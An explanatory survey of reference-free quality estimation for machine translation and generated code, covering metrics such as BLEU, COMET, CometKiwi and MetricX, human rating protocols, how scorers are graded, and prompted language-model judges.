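# Scoring generated text and code without a reference answer

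## What is scored, and against what

Quality estimation predicts how good a system's output is from the input and output, without a correct answer to compare it with. The field developed in machine translation, where services produce far more text than people can check and researchers can test scorers against large collections of human ratings. Developers now also apply quality estimation to program code, database queries and other formal text that language models write.

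The *source* is the input a system receives, such as a sentence to translate, the description of a program, or a question to turn into a database query. The *output*, or *candidate*, is what the system produces. A *reference* is a trusted answer to the same input, such as a professional translation or a working program. A *reference-based metric* gives the output a numerical score for how closely it resembles a reference. Quality estimation (QE), which many papers call *reference-free* scoring, uses only the source and the output.

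Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, illustrate the problem with the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") and the output "I don't speak Spanish!". The output is flawless English, but it mistranslates "we" as "I" and "Italian" as "Spanish", and it adds an exclamation mark. An automatic system can give such an output a score (25% in the illustration), mark the faulty words, or correct the sentence.

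Code can go wrong just as quietly. Suppose the source is "write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers", and the output is this:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the element at position `len(xs) // 2`, where `//` divides and rounds down and Python counts positions from 0. For [1, 2, 3] it returns the element at position 1, which is 2, the correct median. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns the element at position 2, which is 3, but the median is 2.5, the mean of the two middle values. The function is right for every list of odd length and generally wrong for lists of even length. The reference could be a correct program, but more often it is a *test suite*, a set of inputs with expected results. This function passes any suite that contains only odd-length lists. Software testers use the word *oracle*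 for whatever decides whether a result is right.

A score of 25% makes sense for the translation, because a reader still learns that somebody does not speak some language. It makes less sense for the median function, because nobody should use it even though it is a few characters away from correct.

### Comparing the output with a reference

BLEU, the oldest metric still in wide use, counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It takes the geometric mean of the shares of the output's single words, pairs, triples and quadruples that also occur in the reference, and lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. For example, if the reference is "We don't speak Italian." and punctuation marks count as words, the wrong translation "I don't speak Spanish!" matches on two of five words, one of four pairs, and nothing longer. Standard software replaces the zeros with small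 values and gives it about 21 out of 100. The correct translation "Italian isn't a language we speak." gets only about 9, because it shares three words with the reference but no pair.

chrF works in the same spirit on runs of up to six characters. It combines precision (how much of the output occurs in the reference) with recall (how much of the reference occurs in the output), and the usual version gives recall more weight. A wrong word ending then costs only a little, which suits languages with rich inflection.

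BERTScore gives credit for similar words as well as identical ones. A neural network trained on large amounts of text turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. The metric pairs each word of the output with the most similar word of the reference, and vice versa, then computes precision and recall from the similarities. Synonyms therefore get credit, but "Spanish" very likely does too where the reference has "Italian", because the names of languages appear in similar contexts.

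COMET is a learned metric trained to predict human ratings. A network converts the source, output and reference into vectors, and a final stage maps these to a score. The widely used 2022 version was trained on human ratings that the yearly translation campaigns collected between 2017 and 2019, and on a further corpus of rated translations. Because the reference is one of COMET's inputs, its developers could remove it to make CometKiwi, which was trained on the same data and takes only the source and output.

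### Why do without a reference

CometKiwi belongs to one family of reference-free scorers. Another is the *LLM judge*, a general-purpose language model prompted to score or criticise an output. Both can work without a reference, which almost never exists at the moment of use. Someone who already had a good translation of the sentence, or a correct median function, would not need to ask a machine for one. Zerva, Blain and colleagues (2024) accordingly define the task as estimating quality "at run-time" in *Findings of the Quality Estimation Shared Task at WMT 2024*.

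A run-time score has several uses. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, names two: estimating how much work a human editor will have with a translation, and picking out the sentences that need human revision. *Intelligent Hybrid Man-Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2013) adds choosing the best of several candidate translations. The newest use is spotting error-free segments so that a publisher could release them with no further human work. WMT (2026), the yearly machine translation conference, introduced a competition for this task.

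Cost is the other motive. Professional translators traditionally write a test set's references from scratch, and some languages have none. Two of the sixteen language pairs in the conference's 2025 evaluation had no references for the scorers to use. Those for English–Maasai were not ready in time, and the organisers chose not to make any for English–Italian. In 2026 the organisers stopped supplying references written from scratch, and Czech–Ukrainian has no references of any kind. According to WMT, the references that exist are now either machine translations corrected by people or *pseudo-references*, which are machine outputs that stand in for a human answer after automatic selection and review.

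Human references are also a less reliable standard than they used to be. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined campaigns in which annotators rated the human reference alongside the machine systems, without treating it as the standard. The reference came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024.

### From confidence estimation to a merged task

*Automatic Estimation of Simultaneous Interpreter Performance* (2018) credits Blatz and colleagues' *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (2004) with first treating translation quality as something to predict. The motivation was that BLEU needs references, which are not always available. The probabilities that a translation model assigns to its own words are one possible measure of confidence, but *Neural Machine Translation* notes disagreement about how well they match actual quality and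 finds them unreliable for single words. Most work focused instead on separate scorers. QuEst++, a well-known system from 2015, converted each pair of source and translation into a list of numerical features and fitted a regression to examples that already had scores.

For years the usual target was post-editing effort, measured by HTER. An editor corrects the machine translation, and a program divides the smallest number of edits between the original and corrected versions by the length of the corrected version. Turning "I don't speak Spanish!" into "We don't speak Italian." takes three replacements in five words, counting the punctuation mark, so HTER is 0.6. The output "We speak Italian." needs only one insertion and gets a much better score of 0.2, although it means the opposite of the source. Because HTER doesn't measure harm, Specia, Blain and colleagues (2021), in *Findings of the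 WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation*, added a separate exercise in which participants had to flag translations with errors that could mislead a reader on matters such as health, safety or law, including lost negations.

The conference began running a yearly quality estimation task in 2012. The tenth edition, in 2021, drew 1,263 submissions from teams at 19 institutions. A separate metrics task, which usually had references, ran alongside it. The two tasks merged in 2025, with the reference as an optional input, and the merged task continued in 2026. Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026), a copy of the conference programme, lists the latest findings paper under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

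### Where the target scores come from

Human annotators supply the target scores. The simplest protocol is *direct assessment* (DA), in which an annotator reads the source and translation and gives one number from 0 to 100. The guidelines that Specia and colleagues used assign 0–10 to an incorrect translation, 11–29 to one with a few correct keywords but a different overall meaning, 30–50 to one with major mistakes, 51–69 to an understandable text with typos or grammatical errors, 70–90 to one that closely preserves the meaning, and 91–100 to a perfect translation. "I don't speak Spanish!" fits the 11–29 band, which agrees with the 25% in the illustration. Some annotators are harsher than others, so organisers standardise the ratings by subtracting each annotator's average and dividing by that annotator's spread. In the 2024 task, at least three annotators rated each translation, and the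 target was the mean of their standardised scores.

In *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM), expert annotators mark each faulty span, assign it a category such as mistranslation or punctuation, and grade its severity. Each minor error usually takes one point off the score and each major error five. An annotator who marks "I" and "Spanish" as major errors and the exclamation mark as minor gives a score of −11, while one who considers "I" minor gives −7.

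The arithmetic varies between campaigns. Zerva and colleagues also took ten points off for a critical error, subtracted the total from 100, and then divided by the number of words. Taken literally, this formula gives a flawless five-word sentence a score of 20 and a flawless twenty-word sentence a score of 5, so the target score depends on length as well as quality.

*Error span annotation* (ESA) combines error marking with an overall score. Annotators mark error spans as minor or major, without categorising the errors, and then set a slider between 0 and 100, labelled "broken" (0), "flawed" (33), "good" (66) and "perfect" (100). Marking errors first focuses the annotator's attention, but the score is still a judgement and is not calculated from the marked errors. The current variant, *contrastive* ESA (cESA), shows several translations of the same document side by side and allows scores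 only in steps of five.

| Protocol | What the annotator does | Resulting score | Years of ratings in WMT's metrics and evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative ranking | Orders several translations of one source | An order, no absolute value | 2008–15 |
| DA | Gives one number | 0–100 | 2016–22 |
| MQM | Marks errors with category and severity | Sum of penalties | 2020–24, and two language pairs in 2025 |
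| ESA | Marks errors with severity, then gives a number | 0–100 | 2025 |
| cESA | The same, with several translations in view | 0–100 in steps of 5 | 2026 |

*In the Blind* (2026), by Diptesh Kanojia and colleagues, reports on the newest campaign, the 2026 evaluation, which has 102,060 annotated items and 561,481 marked errors over 48 systems. A campaign needs many ratings because single ratings are noisy. In *Contrastive ESA* (2026), Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues had professional translators rate English-to-Japanese translations by nine machine systems and a human. Two annotators scoring the same text differed by 20 points on average when they saw one translation at a time. Showing three at once reduced the gap to 17 points and the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. Annotators who scored the same translation twice differed from their own earlier score by about 10 points. An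 automatic scorer that misses one human rating by 15 points may therefore be as close to it as a second professional would be.

DA, MQM, ESA and cESA each produce a single score for accuracy and fluency combined, so a fluent mistranslation and a clumsy but accurate sentence can get the same score. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) tests a protocol called RATE, in which expert translators mark and categorise errors, then score accuracy and fluency separately. Under RATE, a mistranslation such as "I don't speak Spanish!" could receive full marks for fluency and very few for accuracy.

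### How a scorer is itself graded

Researchers grade a scorer by its agreement with the human ratings at two levels. At the *segment level* they compare scores for single outputs, which were one sentence long until 2024 and are now passages of several sentences. At the *system level* they average each translation system's scores over the whole test set and compare the resulting rankings. A user picking the best of five candidate translations depends on segment-level agreement, while a company choosing a translation provider depends on system-level agreement.

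The simplest measure is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the scorer and the humans prefer the same member. Random guessing gives 50%. If humans rank three translations A, B, C and the scorer ranks them A, C, B, they agree on two of the three pairs, so the accuracy is 67%. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share of pairs in disagreement from the share in agreement, which gives 0.33 here. Spearman's correlation compares positions in the two rankings. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, so it reflects the size of differences, but a few outliers can distort it.

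What a scorer's grade means depends on which pairs of translations are compared. The 2024 quality estimation task computed Spearman's correlation over all the sentences of a test set, so a scorer could earn credit for recognising that a long legal sentence would be translated worse than a greeting. That skill helps in deciding which sentences to send to an editor, but not in choosing between two translations of the same sentence. The merged task of 2025 therefore compares only translations of the same source. It also treats score differences below a threshold, tuned for each scorer, as ties, since human raters often produce ties and scorers with many decimal places hardly ever do. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* (2026), a parallel evaluation for spoken language, also groups its segment-level correlation by source.

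At the system level, simple pairwise accuracy treats a coin-toss difference between two systems like a gulf. *Soft pairwise accuracy* (SPA) corrects this with p-values. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human scores yields a value near 0 if system A is clearly better, near 1 if system B is, and near 0.5 if the data cannot separate them. The same test on the automatic scores yields a second value, and the scorer's credit for the pair is

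1 − |p(human) − p(scorer)|,

averaged over all pairs. Suppose the humans give 0.45 and the scorer 0.55. Simple accuracy records a complete miss, while SPA gives a credit of 0.90, since both sets of scores leave the question open. When Lavie and colleagues graded the same scorers both ways, the results were nearly identical, but SPA sorted the scorers into 20 statistically distinct groups and simple accuracy into only 10. The method has a technical cost: it averages segment scores to stand for a system's score, which is not how BLEU or chrF compute theirs.

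Averaging over many segments cancels random error, so a scorer can rank systems well even if its scores for single outputs are unreliable. In 2025, for example, general language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 were among the best scorers at ranking systems but placed well below the top at ranking translations of the same passage.

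## Scorers trained on human ratings

Developers of trained scorers start with an *encoder*, a network pretrained on large amounts of text in many languages, and train it further on translations that people have rated. *CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) describes a reference-free scorer of this kind in enough detail to trace how it processes a sentence.

### From two texts to one number

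CometKiwi joins the output and the source into one sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), starting with a special marker token. In the Italian example, the marker is followed by "I don't speak Spanish!" and then "Non parliamo italiano". In every layer, the encoder recalculates each token's vector as a mixture over all the tokens, so the vector for "Spanish" can depend on "italiano" as well as on the other English words.

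The encoder has 24 or 32 layers, depending on the version, and each layer produces one vector per token. CometKiwi blends them:

H = λ (β₀H₀ + β₁H₁ + … + βₙHₙ)

Hᵢ holds the token vectors from layer i, and H₀ holds the vectors that enter the first layer. The weights βᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1, and λ scales the result. Training sets the weights and λ, and it can set a weight to exactly zero if a layer doesn't help.

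*Pooling* then reduces the sequence to a single vector. CometKiwi keeps only the marker's vector, which can carry information about the whole pair because the marker has no meaning of its own. A small network with two layers turns this vector into the predicted score ŷ. Training compares ŷ with the human score y and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error:

sentence loss = ½ (y − ŷ)²

If the annotators gave 0.25 and the scorer gives 0.65, the loss is 0.08. An error half as large gives a quarter of the loss, 0.02.

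Expected squared error is lowest when the scorer predicts the average rating annotators would give a translation. The loss is computed separately for each pair of source and output, so it doesn't directly reward ranking two translations of the same sentence correctly.

CometKiwi can also label single words as OK or BAD. A word is BAD if an editor changed it or an annotator marked it as an error. A further layer converts each output word's vector into probabilities for the two labels, and training minimises

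word loss = −(1/m) Σ wᵢ log p(yᵢ),

where m is the number of words, p(yᵢ) is the probability the scorer gave to the correct label of word i, and wᵢ is a weight that can make the rarer label count for more. A probability of 0.5 for the correct label of "Spanish" adds 0.69 to the sum before weighting, and a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. The total loss is a weighted sum of the sentence loss and the word loss. The word labels barely improved the sentence scores: with one encoder, the average Spearman correlation over twelve language pairs rose from 0.635 to 0.637. Their main benefit is that they show where the error is.

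### How the design came about

Researchers designed the inputs of the first scorers by hand. Specia, Shah and colleagues (2013) released *QuEst*, the forerunner of QuEst++. The toolkit computes 80 to 123 features for a source sentence and its translation, depending on the languages. Some features estimate how hard the source is to translate, for example from its length and the rarity of its words. Others estimate how fluent the translation is, or compare the two sentences by length, punctuation, numbers and grammatical structure. When the translation system's internal data are available, the toolkit adds measures of the system's confidence.

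The training sets had only 900 to 3,095 rated sentences, and using more features did not reliably help. On one set with ratings from 1 to 5, the average error was 0.68 with 17 standard features, 0.67 with all 80, and 0.65 with the best 17. Most features also have the same value for "I don't speak Spanish!" and "I don't speak Italian!" because they count things and don't compare meanings.

*Predictor-Estimator using Multilevel Task Learning with Stack Propagation for Neural Quality Estimation* (Kim, Lee and Na, 2017) describes a *predictor-estimator* design that takes its features from a second task that needs no ratings. The first network, the predictor, is trained on millions of ordinary human translations to guess each word from the source and the rest of the translation. The estimator, a much smaller network, is trained on the rated data to turn the predictor's internal vectors into a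 score. For example, if the source is "Non parliamo italiano" and the output has "Spanish" where the predictor gives "Italian" a high probability, the estimator can use that mismatch. The system came first in every part of the 2017 quality estimation task. Its predictions of post-editing effort for English–German had a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with the true values, against 0.40 for the organisers' baseline.

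Training a predictor takes a large collection of translations and a lot of computing. *TransQuest* (Ranasinghe, Orăsan and Mitkov, 2020) replaced the predictor with XLM-R, a public encoder pretrained on 2.5 terabytes of untranslated text in 104 languages. One version encodes source and output together, as CometKiwi later did, and the other encodes them separately and scores the output by the cosine similarity of the two vectors. In the joint version, the marker's vector worked better than an average or maximum over all tokens. With 7,000 rated sentences per language pair, TransQuest won all eight sentence-level contests on DA scores in 2020.

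CometKiwi added much more rated data. Its developers first trained it on 657,000 DA ratings from 24 language pairs, with the references as additional input, and then continued training on the source and output alone. A year later, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, improved Spearman's correlation by up to 0.10 and came first in all the quality estimation tasks they entered.

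### MetricX-25

Google's MetricX-25, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025), uses a general language model as its encoder. The model is adapted from Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model with 12 billion parameters. Gemma normally generates text from left to right, so each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. The adapted version doesn't generate text, and each vector can depend on the whole input. MetricX-25 averages all the token vectors and feeds the result to a final layer, which outputs one number on the scale of MQM penalties, where lower is better.

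The input text contains the source and the translation, each labelled with its language and, where dialects differ, the country. The country helps with translation between two dialects, where much of the text should stay unchanged. The input ends with "Score type: MQM" or "Score type: ESA" because the 2025 evaluation used MQM for some language pairs and ESA for others, and the two protocols produce different score distributions.

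Training has two stages of 10,000 steps each:

1. The model trains on DA ratings from 2015 to 2023. The developers standardise each rating by annotator, average the ratings for each translation, reverse the sign so that lower is better, and cut off values outside −1 to 1. The input has no score type yet.
2. The model trains on an equal mixture of DA ratings, converted to the MQM scale and labelled "ESA", and MQM ratings from 2020 to 2023, labelled "MQM".

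The developers used DA ratings in place of ESA ratings because the two protocols produce similar score distributions. Only one year of ESA ratings existed, and the developers needed it for validation.

They compared training recipes using reference-based versions of the model. On English–German MQM data, pairwise accuracy was 50.4% with DA training alone, 54.7% with MQM training alone, and 55.7% with both stages. On the ESA data, averaged over nine language pairs, the same recipes reached 54.7%, 54.2% and 55.1%. Ties count as a possible answer in this measure, so a random scorer can fall below 50%. One model can therefore learn both kinds of score without losing accuracy on either. The smaller differences are weak evidence because the team trained each recipe only once.

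### With or without a reference

The same network can score output with or without a reference if it is trained on both kinds of input. *xCOMET* (Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues, 2023) gives the network the output followed by the source, the reference, or both. Each training example goes through the network three times, once with each kind of input, and the three losses are added together. When there is no reference at scoring time, xCOMET uses only the source pass. When there is one, it combines the scores from all three passes with a fourth score calculated from the errors it finds. The weights are 1/9 for the source-only pass, 1/3 for each of the other two passes, and 2/9 for the error-based score.

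MetricX needs only one pass and leaves the reference out of its input if there is none. The 2025 version trains on reference-only examples in the first stage but not in the second, because MQM annotators judge a translation against the source. Without references, the combined model reached 54.8% on English–German and 56.7% on Japanese–Chinese, slightly below the 55.0% and 57.2% reached by a version trained only on source and output.

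xCOMET labels each token as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. It merges neighbouring error tokens into a span, gives the span the worst severity within it, and adds up the usual MQM penalties, with ten points for a critical error. The score is (25 − e) / 25, where e is the total penalty, and it never falls below 0. A total of 11 points for "I don't speak Spanish!" becomes a score of 0.56. Training alternates its emphasis. It starts with about a million DA ratings and no error labels, moves to 176,000 MQM examples where the word loss has 98% of the weight, and finishes with 25,000 carefully annotated examples where the word loss has about 5%. Since critical errors are rare in real data, the developers added artificial ones, such as a random sentence in place of the translation or a phrase repeated up to ten times.

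Finding the exact error is much harder than giving a score. The larger xCOMET model got an F1 of 0.255 without references and 0.280 with them, where F1 combines precision and recall over the characters inside error spans. Juraska and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, GemSpanEval, to write out a list of errors instead of labelling tokens. A listed error can be ambiguous, since 21% of the marked spans in one English–German set occur more than once in their text, so GemSpanEval also has to copy neighbouring words to identify the right one. On Japanese–Chinese, the same Gemma model did better without this training. The developers attribute this partly to annotators, whose habits differ between years and languages.

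### Adding other translations of the same source

Human annotators often see several translations of a sentence and can compare them. Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *COMET-poly*, gave a scorer the same opportunity. Their baseline encodes the source and the output separately into vectors s and t, then passes four items to a small network: s, t, their absolute difference |s − t|, and their product s ∗ t, both taken element by element. For each additional translation t₂, the extended version adds

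t₂, |t₂ − t|, t₂ ∗ t.

If t is "I don't speak Spanish!" and t₂, from another system, is "We don't speak Italian.", the difference between their vectors indicates that at least one of the texts is wrong.

The scorer was trained on 600,000 rated segments and tested on eleven language pairs from 2024. Giving it one alternative translation raised Kendall's tau from 0.079 to about 0.12, and additional gains shrank after two alternatives. The alternatives helped most when the scored output was bad, and their own quality hardly mattered. Among the cases that improved most were outputs that copied the source, changed a number, added an explanation or refused to translate. Other systems rarely make the same mistake on the same sentence, so their outputs act as references.

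These correlations are low, partly because the baseline leaves out many of the usual refinements. A prompted general language model with 70 billion parameters reached a tau of 0.199 with no alternatives. With a single alternative, the extended scorer matched it only when the input also included a human score for that alternative (0.207). The extended scorer is much faster than the large model, though. The baseline takes 4.4 seconds for 1,000 scores on one graphics processor, against 196 seconds for the large model. The extended scorer needs several translations of each source, so it suits comparing systems and choosing among candidates, but not checking a single translation.

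### How much rated data exists

Rated translations cover few of the world's languages. The yearly conference collected DA ratings for nearly 50 language pairs from 2015 to 2023, but its MQM annotations since 2020 cover only seven, most of them with English on one side. Zerva and colleagues supplied no new training data for score prediction in the 2024 quality estimation task, and participants had to score translations from English into Spanish and Hindi without official examples.

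A multilingual encoder partly makes up for this, because what it learns from one language pair carries over to others. Five hundred rated examples raised one CometKiwi model's Spearman correlation on Pashto–English from 0.623 to 0.650. The final system's correlation still varies widely by pair, from 0.38 for English–Japanese to 0.87 for Romanian–English. The amount of data does not fully explain this variation, since Nepali–English reached 0.82 and the heavily rated English–German only 0.59. A likely reason is that a scorer can rank translations more easily when some are very bad.

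Developers also look for substitutes for ratings. *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task* (Hrabal, Glembek and colleagues, 2025) describes training on corrections by professional editors in 226 language pairs, with the chrF similarity between each machine translation and its corrected version as the target. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presents BLASER 3, a reference-free scorer from Meta that accepts more than 1,600 source languages. The paper's human ratings cover only 161 language directions, so for most of those languages nobody has checked the scores against human judgment. Checking matters more for rare languages, because systems often produce text in them that looks fluent but is unintelligible or unrelated to the intended language.

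### Scores on unfamiliar text

A scorer can also fail on languages it was trained on if the texts change. Hrabal and colleagues trained versions of the same XLM-R scorer with different target scores. They measured Kendall's tau on a held-out part of the MQM collection, which also supplied training data, and on a test set from the 2022 quality estimation task.

| Final training targets | Held-out part of the MQM collection | 2022 task |
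|---|---|---|
| chrF against corrected translations | 0.095 | 0.276 |
| MQM-type scores only | 0.262 | 0.006 |
| A balanced mix of both | 0.257 | 0.308 |

The version trained on MQM-type scores was the best of the three on familiar data but useless on the 2022 task, although all three of the task's language pairs appear in the MQM collection. A developer who tested only on held-out data would have missed this failure. It also depends on the encoder, because the same targets gave 0.257 on the 2022 task with RemBERT.

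Züfle and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no retraining. Their second scorer retrieves earlier translations of similar sentences, along with their human scores, as additional input. This raised tau from 0.079 to 0.116 on the 2024 data, but the improvement was slight in a preliminary test on a new domain.

### Long documents

Most scorers cannot process a whole chapter. COMET accepts 512 tokens per text, MetricX-24 accepts 1,536 for all its inputs together, and MetricX-25 accepts 4,096. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that, even in shorter passages, deleting one or two sentences from a translation, or from its source so that the translation contained extra text, changed MetricX-24's scores only slightly.

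SEGALE splits the document into sentences, aligns them with the source, and runs an existing scorer on each aligned pair. The aligner represents runs of consecutive sentences as vectors and looks for the matching between source and output with the lowest total penalty. Matching similar vectors adds a small penalty, and leaving a sentence unmatched adds a fixed one. If the fixed penalty is too high, the aligner pairs unrelated sentences, and if it is too low, the aligner skips sentences that do have a translation. SEGALE starts with a high fixed penalty and lowers it in small steps until the share of unmatched sentences suddenly jumps or the average matching penalty becomes suspiciously low, then returns to the previous step.

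Every unmatched sentence gets the worst possible score, which is 0 for COMET and 25 for MetricX. If nine sentences of a ten-sentence document each score 2 on MetricX and the tenth is missing, the average is 4.3.

Wang and colleagues tested SEGALE with CometKiwi on documents from which they had removed a tenth of the translated sentences. Kendall's tau with human judgements was 0.33, about the same as with perfect alignment (0.32), while mwerSegmenter, the older standard tool, reached 0.19. The test favours SEGALE somewhat, because the researchers gave each missing sentence the worst human score, and SEGALE penalises missing sentences in the same way. On unaltered documents the gap was smaller, with 0.28 for SEGALE and 0.25 for mwerSegmenter. Unlike SEGALE, mwerSegmenter also needs a reference translation to find sentence boundaries.

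The team then had seven open-weight language models translate a Chinese book into English in pieces of up to 8,000 tokens. Most did much worse at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, largely because they left out or invented sentences, and one began to summarise instead of translating. Researchers in speech translation, where continuous output has no fixed sentence boundaries, have since adopted the method. *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech* (2026) uses it because mwerSegmenter often cut sentences in two. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) uses it because live translation frequently drops or adds sentences.

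SEGALE still scores each matched group of sentences separately, so it misses errors that only appear across a document. If a character's name changes between chapters, the document's score may barely drop.

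## Language models as scorers of translations

Trained scorers depend on human ratings, which cover few languages and don't always carry over to new kinds of text. A general language model has already learned from text in many languages, and developers can get a score from it without any ratings. They can use the probability the model assigns to a translation or prompt it to judge the translation.

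### The probability of the output

A translation model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, turned these probabilities into scores. Their simplest measure is the average log-probability of the output's tokens:

TP = (1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

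Here x is the source, yₜ is the output's token at position t, and T is the number of tokens. If a model gives the five tokens of "I don't speak Spanish!" the probabilities 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.01 and 0.1, TP is −1.75. TP is −0.16 for "We don't speak Italian." if the first token gets 0.7 and the others get 0.9.

An average can hide one bad word in a long sentence. Nineteen tokens with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.01 have an average log-probability of −0.33, which is not far from the score of the correct translation. Fomicheva and colleagues therefore also measured how much the log-probabilities vary within a sentence.

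A harder problem is that neural networks are often overconfident, especially on inputs unlike their training data. To address this, the team used *dropout*, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network. They left it on while scoring and ran the model several times, so each pass gave a slightly different TP. The mean and the variance of these values each serve as a score. If three passes give −1.2, −1.7 and −2.8, the mean is −1.9 and the variance is 0.45. A high variance suggests the model is unsure. In another version, the model writes a new translation in each pass, and the score is the average similarity between these translations. If "Italian" appears in some passes and "Spanish" in others, the similarity falls.

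The team tested these measures against direct assessment ratings of Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs, and the best ones rivalled the trained scorers of the time. But they all give higher scores to expected wording. For example, "Italian isn't a language we speak" is correct, but a model would probably give it a low probability because few translators would phrase it that way.

UvA-MT, an entry in the 2025 evaluation, tried to correct this by *calibrating* the model, which means training it to give better translations higher probability. The method comes from *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025), which measures quality with automatic metrics. UvA-MT applied it to Gemma 3 12B and scored each translation by its average token likelihood.

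Likelihood ranked translation systems poorly. Lavie and colleagues report a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.466, the lowest of all the scorers, while a control scorer that saw only the source text reached 0.509. The model used for likelihood scoring also competed as a translator, so it scored some of its own output. Likelihood worked better for detecting catastrophic translations. In English–Serbian, where some systems wrote in the wrong script, UvA-MT detected them with an F1 of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for CometKiwi and 0.74 for GPT-4.1.

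### Asking for a number

GEMBA, which Tom Kocmi and Christian Federmann introduced in 2023, is the best-known prompt for an LLM judge. It names the two languages and asks for a score from 0 to 100. The scale runs from "No meaning preserved" through "Some meaning preserved" and "Most meaning preserved and few grammar mistakes" to "Perfect meaning and grammar". The prompt then gives the source and the translation and ends with "Score (0-100):", which the model completes. A second version adds a human reference translation.

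*TASER* (Maheswaran, Carini and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer prompt and a *reasoning model*, which generates intermediate steps before it answers. It prompts OpenAI's o3 to compare the meaning of source and translation, then examine fluency and grammar, and then combine the findings into a score from 1 to 100. This structured prompt worked better than a simple open-ended one. On the 2024 evaluation data, TASER without references ranked systems with a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.872, ahead of 0.861 for xCOMET, the best earlier metric. The improvement may come from the prompt rather than the reasoning, since the team did not give the same prompt to other models. OpenAI may also have trained o3 on the 2024 data, which were already public.

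The *Pterodactyl* system (Garland and Berger, 2026) prompts a language model to score each segment without listing errors or justifying the score. Garland and Berger chose the prompt and model by *ROC analysis*, which measures how well scores separate error-free translations from faulty ones. Its summary figure is the probability that a randomly chosen error-free translation scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. They discarded prompts that did no better than CometKiwi and xCOMET, refined the rest, and took the cheapest and fastest of those that performed about equally well. They settled on GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, scoring up to 20 segments per request. Scoring the whole 2026 test set took 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens. Their development data with human ratings covered only English–Chinese and English–German, so they had little evidence about the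 other 19 language pairs.

### How judges use the source and the reference

A judge should work by comparing the translation with the source, but a fluent translation is also more likely to be a good one, so a judge could do fairly well without any comparison. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Source Language*, tested this by giving models the GEMBA prompt with different parts left out. They used human MQM scores from 2022 for three language pairs. GPT-3.5 produced these results:

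| Text in the prompt | Accuracy in ranking systems | Kendall's tau for English–German segments |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 0.759 | 0.181 |
| Source and translation | 0.876 | 0.212 |
| Reference and translation | 0.891 | 0.284 |
| Source, reference and translation | 0.876 | 0.255 |

Scoring the translation alone gave results well above chance, which the team attributes to fluency. Adding the source to the prompt helped when there was no reference, but made the scores worse when there was one.

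The researchers summarised the effect of each text with its *Shapley value*, the average gain from adding it across the possible orders. On English–German segments, adding the source to the translation alone raised tau by 0.031, but adding it when the reference was already there lowered tau by 0.029. The source therefore contributed almost nothing on average, with a Shapley value of 0.001, compared with 0.073 for the reference. For Llama 2 7B, an open model, adding the source lowered tau even without a reference, from 0.052 to −0.010. Training the models on MQM data improved their scores but did not remove the harmful effect of the source.

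These models are now several generations old. With o3, Maheswaran and colleagues got 0.872 without a reference and 0.864 with one at the same reasoning setting. A model that judged mainly by fluency would be unlikely to do so well, so o3 probably makes real use of the source. The experiment doesn't show how much, because the team never tested o3 without the source. In the harder 2025 evaluation, TASER still ranked segments better with references.

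### Asking for a list of errors

GEMBA-MQM, a successor to GEMBA, prompts the model to list errors as a human MQM annotator would. A program then converts the list into a score. *GEMBA-MQM V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025) describes the latest version, which uses GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt defines three severities, lists the error types and gives one worked example. It also contains the whole source document as context, although the model judges one paragraph at a time. For each error the model returns a severity, a type such as "accuracy/mistranslation", and a short description. It doesn't mark the exact words, because that is difficult for language models.

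The penalty is 25 points for a critical error, 5 for a major one, 1 for most minor ones and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors. For "I don't speak Spanish!", the model might list "I" for "we" and "Spanish" for "Italian" as major mistranslations and the exclamation mark as a minor punctuation error. The conference's own scoring rule, given in the WMT26 (2026) instructions for the span detection task, starts from 100 and subtracts 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one.

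| Scoring rule | "I" | "Spanish" | "!" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual human MQM weights | 5 | 5 | 1 | −11 |
| GEMBA-MQM V2 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | −10.1 |
| GEMBA-MQM V2, with "Spanish" as critical | 5 | 25 | 0.1 | −30.1 |
| WMT26 conversion | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 77.5 |

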